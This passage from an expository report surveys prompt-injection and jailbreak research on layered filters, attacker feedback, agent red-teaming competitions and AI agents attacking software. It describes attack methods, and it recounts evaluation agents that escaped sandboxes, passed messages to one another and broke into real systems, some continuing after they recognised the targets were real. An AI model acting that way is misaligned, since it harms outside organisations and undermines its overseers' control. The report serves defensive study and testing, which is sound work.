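The adaptive results for GPT-5 Mini are harder to interpret. The attack succeeded more often with the Protect AI filter than without it, probably because of chance and some tasks that the researchers left out for that filter. Spotlighting appears to have cut success from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness. With 80 tasks, the 95% margin of error on that 28-point drop is about 15 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the researchers report that results varied a lot between runs of the search, and expect that more attempts would break this model too.

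Some defences made the agent worse at its ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without the Protect AI filter and 39% with it. The study did not test every known defence. It left out those in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted data, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. The result therefore does not mean that every known defence fails.

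#### What knowing the design added

The study varied the attacker's knowledge for one defence, MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from instructions hidden in the data, and MELON raises an alarm.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. An adaptive search with no information about MELON reached 76%. With the MELON paper and its code, the search reached 95% because it found instructions that took effect only in the first run. Most of the gain, 53 points, therefore came from letting an uninformed attacker try again and learn from the results. Knowing the design added another 19 points. If both searches used the same 80 tasks, the margin of error on those 19 points is roughly 11 points either way, so knowledge probably did help.

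#### The human attackers

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

Twenty-nine of the competition's tasks had also gone through the automated search. At least one person succeeded at each, while the search succeeded at 69%. Much of that difference comes from comparing hundreds of people with one run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded at 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

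The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence's strength. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% worked with it. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks that much easier. The organisers paid a prize for the shortest successful attack, so people who had found one probably kept submitting shorter versions.

### STACK: attacking a chain of filters one part at a time

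AI companies increasingly protect a model with several safeguards in a row, hoping that one will stop an attack that gets past another. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built such a chain from public components. A filter reads the user's request, the model Qwen3-14B writes an answer, and a second filter reads the answer. The user sees the answer only if both filters score their text below a threshold. The researchers made the attacker's task harder by setting the thresholds so strictly that the chain refused 15% of harmless requests, which they consider too many for most products.

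The first experiments used three existing attacks that were not designed for chains. The main test was ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests for help with weapons. The best attack rewords each request in more persuasive language up to 40 times and counts as successful if any version works. It succeeded on 99% of the requests when the model had no filters. The success rates of all three attacks fell to 0% when the filters were built from Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, by giving it instructions and a few examples.

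The researchers then designed an attack for the chain. They used the same rewording to get past the model. A program searched for one piece of text to get requests past the first filter and another to get answers past the second. The best combination succeeded on 71% of the requests. The attacker could not see weights or scores, but could tell which part of the chain had blocked each attempt. The search took 507 hours on a high-end processor and cost about $1,000, not counting earlier trial and error.

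The attacks that scored 0% and 71% were both allowed 40 rewordings per request, but only the second benefited from that search. The gap therefore shows what an attack designed for the chain can do, but does not isolate the effect of any particular information.

STACK is short for "staged attack", where "staged" means that the researchers attacked the parts of the chain in turn. The attacker's permitted knowledge and access did not change between these steps, so the whole attack could take place within one phase of a staged evaluation.

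#### The transfer attack

McKenzie and colleagues also simulated an attacker who cannot tell which part of the chain blocked a request. This attacker builds a substitute chain from different public filters, finds attacks against it with full access to the filters' scores, and then uses those attacks on the real target. The method succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests and cost about $30 in computing time. The target received only the 40 rewordings of each request, which makes the attack harder to detect.

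The summary of *STACK* describes this as an attack with no access to the target, which is a slight overstatement. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising attacks by testing them against the target's individual filters. They say an attacker could have made the same choice by trying pairs of attacks on the whole chain. That is plausible, but it would have taken more queries, and they did not show that it would reach 33%.

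The transfer attack would also fail against a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it, because the text that misled the second filter came at the end of the answer, after the harmful part.

### What feedback is worth to an attacker

An attacker gains a lot from knowing which part of a chain blocked an attempt, because they can then solve one part at a time. Suppose a chain has three parts, and 1 in 100 of the attacker's ideas gets past each part. If the attacker can tell where each attempt stopped, and can keep what has already worked, they need on average

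100 + 100 + 100 = 300

attempts. If they learn only that the whole attempt failed, all three ideas must be right at once, which takes on average

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

attempts. Real chains are less tidy. In STACK, the text that got past the filters also distracted the model, so that it gave fewer useful answers than it did to rewording alone. And the attacker had to work from front to back, because a request blocked by the first filter reveals nothing about the later parts.

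STACK does not directly measure the advantage of having feedback about individual parts. The 71% attack had this feedback and the transfer attack was meant to work without it, but the two also differed in computing budget and search method. A fair test would run the same search with and without the feedback.

*CoER* (2026) reports a test of that kind on a single model without a chain of filters. A trained attacker had at most three attempts at each of 1,187 cases. When the researchers withheld its earlier attempts and everything it could learn from them, it succeeded in 109 fewer cases, a drop of 9.2 percentage points. An attacker can learn little in three attempts, so feedback may help more in a longer attack.

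McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which part of the system blocked a request. Every refusal should look the same, whether it comes from a filter or the model. A developer could do this by having the model write a refusal whenever a filter blocks something. Attackers can also tell which part blocked a request by how quickly the refusal arrives, so every request should pass through the whole chain, even if the first filter has already rejected it. This uses computing time on answers nobody will see, and honest users learn less about why the system refused them.

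Hiding this feedback does not stop attacks developed on a substitute filter. To make such attacks harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their filters or closely related ones, and to train their filters on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

They also used the approach to find weaknesses in commercial systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies accepted that the answers were harmful, and fixed some of the weaknesses.

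### Experiments in 2026 that vary the attacker's knowledge

Some designers now test their defences against attackers with different levels of knowledge, but not all do. *MINE* (2026) tests a defence against attackers who don't know its settings and against one who knows the whole algorithm and every setting. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) also distinguishes attackers who know about its defence from those who don't, but its experiments use only fixed attacks by unaware attackers.

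*Persona Guardrail* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of attackers with different levels of knowledge. It introduces a filter that checks requests to an AI agent against a list of permitted purposes. It tests the filter using several AI models as attackers, with three levels of information: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, and the exact text of the list.

Knowing the exact model did not help attackers who already knew the filter was there. The list helped most, but the filter still blocked more than 85% of the strongest attacker's attempts and at least 90% in all other conditions. This suggests that designers should ask which facts help an attacker, because keeping some facts secret may give little protection.

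The percentages are for single attacks, so the risk from repeated attacks is higher. If up to 15% get through, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts could have an 80% chance of at least one success. The attacking models also refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so an attacker that refused less often might have succeeded more often.

*VeriGrey* (2026) compares an attacking program that has partial inside information with one that has none. The percentages show how often each program made an AI agent carry out a planted task.

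| Defence | Outside only | Partial inside information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 28.5 points |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.4% | 65.2% | 47.8 points |
| Injection detector | 5.2% | 21.6% | 16.4 points |
| Tool filter | 12.8% | 17.4% | 4.6 points |

Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, appears to help against the outside attacker but does almost nothing against the better-informed one. The tool filter has a similar effect on both. Someone who tested only from outside would have ranked the two defences fairly close together. The programs may also differ in how well they search, so the last column could overstate how much the information helps an attacker.

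*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests a defence for medical AI systems on 100 exam questions. An informed attacker knew the defence and used fixed texts, each aimed at one of the defence's steps. A persistent attacker rewrote its text up to five times after seeing the system's answers. With the defence in place, the informed attacker succeeded 3% to 14% of the time and the persistent attacker 27% to 35%. Without it, the rates were 19% to 52% and 54% to 84%. The persistent attacker was therefore stronger even without the defence, but the defence also reduced its success by less, at most 60% compared with at least 70% for the informed attacker. As with MELON, a few rounds of feedback seem to have helped the attacker more than a description of the design.

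### Are fully informed attackers realistic?

Designers can object that real attackers rarely have a defence's source code, so a test that provides it exaggerates the danger. The designers of one image defence studied by Athalye and colleagues made a similar reply. Their method cuts a picture into patches and replaces them with patches from clean pictures, and they said it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how it replaced the patches.

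Athalye and colleagues accept that some details can stay secret from the attacker. Their own attackers knew how each defence used randomness, but not the random numbers it would draw. Kerckhoffs similarly assumed that the enemy had the cipher machine but not the key. Athalye and colleagues think that in any convincing test, the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and how its designers trained it, and be able to send it inputs.

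One reason is that designs leak. *Just Ask* (2026) describes AI agents that try to extract the hidden instructions companies give their models. In a controlled test, the researchers scored how closely the extracted text matched the original in meaning. The average was 0.72 without protection and 0.59 when the model had a detailed description of the extraction methods and orders to resist them. A simple instruction to keep the text secret made little difference. But these scores don't measure whether the wording matched. The attackers in the *Persona Guardrail* tests had the exact wording of the list, and an approximate copy might have helped them less.

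Attackers can also succeed without knowing how a defence is designed. The transfer attack in STACK used a substitute for the target system, the search that used no knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, and the people in the competition did not know which defences they faced. Persistence can also make up for missing knowledge. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 500-round attacks from outside on systems that were supposed to keep information secret. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for about 250 rounds and then collapsed. An output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, although attackers who knew how it worked might have done better.

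Transferred attacks also have limits. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks collected in a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But a group of cooperating AI agents searching for new attacks could still trick models that had seemed robust. The researchers had switched off the protections Google places around its Gemini models, so the finding applies only to the models themselves.

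The objection is therefore partly right. Informed and uninformed attackers can get very different results, as they did against Prompt Sandwiching, but the uninformed result can become outdated as soon as somebody extracts a prompt or publishes a method. A designer who claims that a defence is secure should report the informed result, and can report the uninformed one beside it.

A useful further test would give the attacker the full design but withhold something the defender can easily change. MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one, and its designers could change the wording as often as they liked. The informed attacker had the published code, so its 95% success rate doesn't show whether a new wording would have helped. Running the same search with the wording kept secret would show whether that secrecy protects the system even when the attacker knows the rest of the design.

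## Experiments with AI attackers given different information

AI agents can attack ordinary software as well as other AI systems. In these experiments, an agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. Each run starts with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give an agent the source code in one run and withhold it in the next without the carry-over effects that affect tests with people. They can also afford many runs. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports 600 completed runs for about $41 in model fees.

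### What the source code adds

David and Gervais built 20 small programs, each with one deliberate flaw that an attacker could reach over a network. Ten were web services and ten were compiled C programs. In white-box runs, the agents received a read-only copy of the source code. In black-box runs, they attacked the same program through the same connection without the source code, so the attack surface stayed the same.

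The researchers built 15 attackers by combining three language models with five ways of organising agents. Each one attacked every program once with access to its code (white-box) and once without (black-box). A run counted as a success if the attacker named the right type of flaw and a separate program confirmed that the attack worked. The attackers succeeded in 67.0% of white-box runs and 32.7% of black-box runs, but the difference varied greatly between flaws.

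| Flaw | With source code | Without source code |
|---|---|---|
| Login form that passes database commands through | 100% | 100% |
| Account page that doesn't check who is asking | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Login tokens accepted without checking the signature | 100% | 40.0% |
| Wrongly calculated memory size | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| Privileged password written into the code | 73.3% | 0% |
| Use of memory already released | 0% | 0% |

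All 15 attackers found the flaw in the login form, both with and without the code. Such a form tends to react visibly to routine tests, so an attacker hardly needs the code. For the wrongly calculated memory size, 13 of 15 attackers succeeded with the code and only 1 of 15 without it. An error like that may have no visible effect until someone sends an unusual input, and the code shows which input to send. An owner who had tested both programs only from outside would have found the first flaw and probably missed the second.

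The password is a special case, because it was a key stored in the code, and handing over the source code gave it away.

In the last row, all 15 attackers with the source code identified the right type of flaw, but none produced a working attack. The same was true of another C program. With two more, between half and three-quarters of the attackers identified the flaw, but none could exploit it. If David and Gervais had counted correct identification as success, the advantage of having the code would have been 51 points instead of 34.

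The programs were only 15 to 44 lines long, so an agent with the code could read all of it at once. The advantage was much smaller in real applications. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 132 publicly disclosed flaws and found that giving them the source code raised the success rate from 11.11% to 18.06%.

These were business-logic flaws, in which software carries out a normal operation that it should have refused. In one, a user who was allowed to create access tokens only for their own account could create one for an administrator. An agent can see from the code what the program does, but it still has to work out what the program should forbid. One agent read a function that stopped a running task without checking who had asked, but the agent never tried to stop another user's task.

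Yang and colleagues did not give agents that had the source code any notes, outputs or results from the runs without it. They also started every run with a fresh copy of the application, so no agent could read what an earlier run had left behind.

The code also helped some agents far more than others, adding 13.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.3 for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 ranked fourth of the six agents without the code and second with it, so a black-box test alone would have understated how dangerous it was, relative to the other agents, to a company whose code had leaked.

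For five flaws, at least one agent succeeded without the code but none succeeded with it. Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, so either the code distracted the agents or these results were due to chance. Chance is plausible because each agent attempted each flaw only once in each condition. When the researchers repeated 20 selected attempts, five of the ten that had originally succeeded failed. The repeats show that a single attempt can be misleading, but not how often agents do worse with the code, because the researchers chose the 20 to include those cases.

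### Better information or a better attacker

An attacker with more information is often also better designed, as in many of the experiments on AI defences. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of information and design in *AXE*. Their system, also called AXE, divides an attack between agents that plan, read code and carry out the plan. They tested it on 40 critical flaws in real web applications and counted a flaw as exploited if at least one of five runs succeeded.

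| | Running application only | Source code, type of flaw and location added |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | 10% | 17.5% |
| AXE | 10% | 30% |

Inside information raised AXE's success rate by 20 points. AXE beat a single agent by 12.5 points when both had that information, but did no better than the other agents when neither had it. This suggests that AXE's design helped mainly by making better use of the information. The evidence is incomplete, because the 10% in the top row comes from two older tools and the 17.5% comes from a different agent.

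These percentages come from small counts. AXE exploited 12 flaws with the information and 4 without it, and the 4 were among the 12. If the information had no effect, all eight differences would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. AXE also exploited five flaws that the single agent missed, and missed none that the single agent exploited. If the two designs were equally effective, all five differences would favor the same one about 6% of the time. The evidence that the information helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that AXE's design did.

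AXE received unusually good information, because the researchers worked out each flaw's location by hand from repairs, security notices and public exploits. The 20 points therefore measure the value of an accurate bug report as well as of the source code. Even so, in 4 of the 25 failures that Sajadi and colleagues analysed, the type of flaw stated in the report led AXE to expect too narrow an attack, such as reading a file when the flaw allowed an attacker to create or delete one.

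Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, varied the bug report itself. They collected 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards and tested eight agents at four levels of information:

- nothing about the flaw
- its type
- its type and the title of the original report
- the full report.

The agents had the source code at every level, so the term "white-box" would cover all four and hide the difference between them.

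The best agent succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks with no information about the flaw, and success rates ranged from 32.5% to 67.5% with the full report. These results are not directly comparable because the scoring also changed. An agent with no information could succeed by exploiting any flaw listed for that system, while an agent with the full report had to carry out one particular attack and could see the test used to score it.

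The first two levels make a better comparison. With no information, the eight agents found flaws that had earned $9,700 in rewards, counting a flaw once for each agent that found it. When the agents knew the type of flaw, the total rose to $18,705. Reward money is a rough measure, since single rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485 and one valuable flaw could change the total a great deal.

The standard catalogue that supplied the types had fewer than 1,000 entries, so naming one removes at most about ten bits of uncertainty. An attacker without that hint could try each type in turn, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could use extra computing in this way to get better results. David and Gervais also found that extra computing could partly make up for missing information. One of their designs ran three agents separately and kept the best result. Compared with a single agent, it raised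 success from 33.3% to 53.3% without the source code, but only from 68.3% to 75.0% with it.

### What an agent remembers from training

An AI agent with no memory of earlier runs may still have information about the target, because its model was trained on large amounts of public text. That text can include the software's manuals, its source code and published accounts of its flaws. A run meant to test an uninformed attacker may therefore test one that already has the information being withheld.

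Yang and colleagues removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details from all 132 applications. They then restored the names for 20 of the flaws and ran the six agents again. Their success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. For a flaw in a file-sharing program called Copyparty, successful runs rose from 2 out of 12 to all 12.

This gain of almost 20 points is larger than the 7-point gain from source code in the main experiment. The researchers chose the 20 flaws for a balanced mix of earlier successes and failures, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. But almost any black-box attacker would know a product's name, and most reports wouldn't list it as information given to the testers.

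Giving agents the program's name turned 64 failures into successes, but it also turned 17 successes into failures. The name misled one agent, which recognised the program and spent its run on old flaws unrelated to the one it was being tested on.

Whether to hide the product's name depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company that is slow to install patches should leave the name visible, because real attackers will recognise the product and look up its known flaws. Hiding the name is better for estimating how well agents find unpublished flaws, although it also stops them from using general knowledge of the product that a real attacker could use.

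Researchers can also choose flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The AXE tests used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, on flaws disclosed from May 2024 onwards. In BountyBench, $7,920 of the $9,700 in rewards was for flaws disclosed after the model's cut-off date. Memory of the disclosures can't explain the results on these flaws, although the models may still have known the software.

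### How far the results apply

More runs do not make up for having few targets. When given source code, David and Gervais's single agent succeeded 68.3% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 50% to 85% because the result depended heavily on which 20 programs they had built. Hundreds more runs on the same programs would leave most of that uncertainty.

The results also transfer poorly to human attackers. Agents in the business-logic tests sometimes failed in ways that a competent person would not. One made more than 100 tool calls, mostly trying order numbers it had made up, without creating an order to test. Another took a page as proof of access even though the page contained the text "401 Unauthorized". People might gain more from the source code than these agents did, or need it less, because they can spend weeks on a system and ask colleagues for help.

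Yang and colleagues raised the limits for eight agents from 20 minutes and $5 per attempt to 60 minutes and $50, and tested them on ten flaws that nobody had found. Of the 139 attempts that went ahead, eight succeeded, and five of those finished within the original limits. A second try or a newer model may therefore have mattered as much as the extra time.

All these figures go out of date quickly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the BountyBench agents ran on models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their low success rates are weak evidence of what agents can do in October 2026. With a better model, information may become more or less valuable, because the model might make better use of the code or might find from outside what an older one could find only in the code. Testers who want a current answer have to repeat the tests at every level of information with each new model.

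OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra in the larger-budget test, so Yang and colleagues could not score the model. Developers often run their own models with fewer safeguards to find out what they can do, which makes the safety of the test depend more on how well its environment is isolated.

### When the attack surface was larger than intended

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations escaped their test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

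OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached the internet from sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. Each agent's sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found a way to the internet through the service. Many runs shared it, and the agents also used it to leave messages for one another.

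The messages undermined the experiment even before the break-in. Agents that should have started with no information could read what others had discovered, use their routes to new systems and build on their work. This gave them more knowledge, surface and budget than the testers had allowed. Success rates from such runs are hard to interpret because one agent's success may depend on another's discoveries.

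Difficult tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Agents have more reason to look for ways around the rules when they cannot succeed within them and have no accepted way to give up.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the evaluations earlier. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage on 4 July, security staff rebuilt the package service, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, after the break-in.

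OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, and tightening control over its models' weights. It is also using more computing power to monitor the agents' written reasoning so that staff can intervene sooner.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, the agents reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

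In this case, the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic's instructions said that the environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided it, had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the agents could search for their target, so the agents mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

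Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection supports that view, but the models' behaviour fits it less well. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases.

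Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor evaluation records continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside suppliers more rigorously. Spot checks would probably not have been enough, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

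Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Such instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but they do not physically stop an agent. Some of OpenAI's agents continued after reasoning that their actions might be unauthorised.

Operators can check the physical boundary before an evaluation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. That would have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it might have missed the problem at OpenAI, where the agents' route out was a service they had permission to use. Operators can also leave a harmless marker in every shared service during one run and check whether agents in the next run can read it. If they can, the runs are not independent, and the shared service may also be a way out of the sandbox.

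## Tests that widen the ways into an AI agent

The agents in those cyber evaluations were the attackers, but an agent that does office work is more often a target. Many of the features its owner adds give strangers another way to reach it. An agent that reads email, for example, takes in text from anyone who knows the address, while someone who wants to misuse a chatbot has to type into it. Testers can open these entry points to attackers one at a time, as the reservoir's red team did when it moved from the radio link to the camera computer.

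### How an agent's attack surface grows

Suppose the water company gives its office staff an AI assistant that only answers typed questions. An attacker has to be a member of staff or get hold of a staff account.

The company then lets the assistant look up documents. An attacker can now hide instructions in a file, but they take effect only if somebody's question leads the assistant to that file. Email opens the assistant to outsiders, whose instructions can reach it when the user makes an ordinary request to summarise the inbox. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a crafted email expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. A browser opens the assistant further, to anyone who can publish a web page or comment on one, and one page can send the assistant to another.

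Qi and colleagues point out that an injection that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent with tools run code or send data away. A misled assistant that can read email but not send anything might give its user a false summary. If it can also send email, it might forward the inbox to a stranger. Reading and sending together are therefore much more dangerous than either alone, like the documents and the camera foothold in the earlier four-way comparison.

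An attack stored in an assistant's memory can take effect long after the user has deleted the email that carried it. A tester who stops watching when the assistant replies would miss the delayed effect, and leaving the attack in memory would contaminate the next run.

An agent may be able to reach other agents that have permissions it lacks. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built 46 attack scenarios around 10 existing open-source agent applications. In one, an ordinary employee shares a group chat with an agent called Morty. Morty can contact Meeseeks, an agent that holds a confidential memo about a takeover and that the employee cannot contact.

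An automated attacker playing the employee asked Morty for the memo's figures, and Morty refused. In its fourth message, the attacker claimed that a project lead had approved the request, and Morty accepted this without checking. In its fifth and last message, the attacker told Morty to ask Meeseeks directly. Morty did so without mentioning who wanted the figures, Meeseeks supplied them, and Morty posted them in the group. The employee could not contact Meeseeks directly, so testing Meeseeks alone would have missed the leak.

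Each added feature needs its own test because it can expose the assistant to a different attacker or allow a different kind of damage. But an assistant with six optional features has 64 possible versions, and adding a feature may also change how the assistant behaves. Testers can avoid both problems by keeping the complete assistant and changing only which channel the attacker may write to.

GreyZone includes a set of scenarios like this for a home-automation agent. The attacker always wants the agent to reveal the state of the household's devices, but the instructions arrive through a camera feed, a web page, media metadata or a device's announcement on the local network. Zhou and colleagues have reported only two trial attacks, neither on this agent, so they have not yet made the comparison.

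### Counting successes in a crowd

Most of the evidence on attacks against agents comes from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models, without knowing which model they faced. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings, for example as a medical clerk or a shopping assistant. Gray Swan added new targets and agent abilities each week.

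Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (3.4%) got an agent to break its rules.

That figure measures success per attempt, not an attacker's chance of eventually getting in. Someone who breaks in after 28 failures has a success rate of only 3.4%, and the average participant made about 900 attempts. Some of the failures were presumably early probes, and some of the successes were repeats, since participants could reuse a working trick on other models and some prizes rewarded the number of successes. Together, the participants made every model fail on every target behaviour.

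The organisers instead divided successes by user sessions, which gave 12.7%. Sessions evidently averaged several attempts, so this figure is closer to the success rate for one sitting. It doesn't measure the success rate of a determined attacker, who can start another session.

Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while instructions hidden in the agent's data succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as deleting a calendar, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These differences don't isolate the effect of the entry point, because the organisers didn't pair each typed attack with a hidden one in the same task. One of the four categories of rule-breaking had no result for hidden instructions.

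In the hidden-instruction examples they published, the organisers also placed the attacker's text directly into data the agent was about to read. A real attacker would first have to get the text there, so the 27.1% is more like the success rate of a red team that was given a foothold.

After the competition, the organisers replayed 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models, some of which had not taken part. With one attack per target, agents broke their rules on 20% to 60% of targets, and with ten the rate approached 100% for most models. The replay simulates an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks, as many real attackers will, because people share methods that work.

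A later Gray Swan competition produced a similar raw success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts by 464 people, or 3.2%. But these attackers had a harder goal, because they had to make the agent do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in its final reply. Comparing 3.2% with 3.4% therefore doesn't show whether agents had become safer.

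### Proof that an attack took effect

All these counts depend on who or what decides whether an attack worked. The 2025 competition used programs to check the agent's actions, panels of three language models to judge its answers, or both. Participants could appeal, with final appeals going to people at the UK institute.

Prize money gives participants a reason to look for gaps in the judging as well as in the agent, and the organisers later found some false successes. One agent had orders not to write French, and a participant got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. The word is French, but repeating it doesn't really make a French text. Another task was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant persuaded the agent that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair.

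Zhou and colleagues rely on the application's own records instead. An agent may claim to have leaked a secret when it hasn't, or give an innocent reply after emailing a customer's order history to a stranger. Each GreyZone scenario therefore has a checking program with separate access to the application. For example, the program detects unauthorised refunds by looking for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that allowed none. For the banking agent, it starts recording transactions only after the attacker has planted the false invoice, so it doesn't count the attacker's preparations as the agent's actions. In the takeover case, the checking program found the memo's figures both in the messages between the two agents and in the group chat.

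A failed attack needs checking too. If the attacker's text never reaches the agent, or the run times out, the agent hasn't resisted anything. GreyZone records such runs separately.

In the other trial, an automated attacker sent ten messages asking a coding agent to post a secret key. The agent never included the key in its replies, but it did agree to test whether the key worked for a login. It reported the error it received, which the attacker used as an excuse for its next request. Zhou and colleagues count the attack as a failure, but say that such a result shows only that this attacker did not produce this violation under these conditions, not that the agent is secure.

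Zhou and colleagues' program searches for a known key, so it could miss one that the agent had disguised or split up. They also ran some applications with simulated outside services, which may behave differently from real ones.

### Email attacks against changing defences

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge tested whether an incoming email could get past defences and make an AI assistant take an unauthorised action. The assistant could read a simulated inbox and send email (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Participants wrote one email to it, trying to make it send a set message to a set address.

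The challenge had four retrieval levels. The user asked for a summary of two emails at Level 1 and ten at Level 2. At Level 3, the assistant searched the inbox for a topic, so the attacker's email had to appear relevant. Level 4 also required the attacker to obtain a figure from someone else's email.

Each level came with two language models and five defence settings, for 40 combinations:

- spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them
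- a text classifier
- TaskTracker, which looks inside the model for signs that its task has changed
- a language model acting as a judge
- all of these together.

Participants knew how the defences worked, but not the assistant's exact instructions or the name of its sending tool. They couldn't see its replies, but after each submission they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had caught it, and whether the assistant had sent the right message. As in STACK, this feedback let them work on one obstacle at a time.

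The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. Around 24,400 emails led the assistant to produce the right message and address. The defences flagged about 21,400 of these, leaving about 3,000, or 0.8% of all submissions, that passed every stage. Emails that the defences missed triggered the sending tool 4% of the time, compared with 19% for those they caught. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the assistant. Harmless emails that participants sent to probe the defences may account for part of the gap.

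To compare the defences, the researchers measured what share of the teams that attempted a combination eventually beat it. This avoids giving extra weight to a team that submits thousands of emails. At Level 4 with the model GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. Only 17% beat all the defences together.

Successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before beating the classifier, 159 before beating TaskTracker and 506 before beating the judge. These averages leave out teams that gave up, whose results are censored. Since the most teams failed against the judge, its advantage is probably larger than the difference in averages.

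Stacking the defences wrongly flags more of honest users' emails than using any one defence alone. In a later check on 1,000 real business emails, 10% were wrongly flagged by at least one defence, while no single defence flagged more than 6%.

#### The second phase

Microsoft strengthened the defences and reopened the challenge in March and April 2025. It updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, gave the assistant defensive instructions, and removed special markers that attackers had used to make an email look like a new request from the user. It also blocked close copies of attacks from the first phase and kept only the first two retrieval levels.

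Attackers did worse. The share of distinct emails that triggered the sending tool, including those a defence caught, fell from 15% to 10%. Nobody beat all the defences at once when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini.

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that they can't tell which change caused the drop, because they made so many at once. The attackers had also changed. Of the emails that triggered the tool, the original classifier caught 60% in the first phase and 42% in the second, while the original TaskTracker caught 76% and then 90%. The second-phase emails were therefore better at getting past the classifier but worse at getting past TaskTracker.

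In the challenge's GPT-4o-mini tests, the two-email inbox was the hardest of the four levels to attack, even though its search always delivered the attacker's email. More surrounding text seems to have helped the attackers, so a test report should state how much the agent had to read.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

Competitions change the attackers, the attacks and the number of tries all at once. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published a smaller government study that varied the attacks and the number of tries separately. It tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

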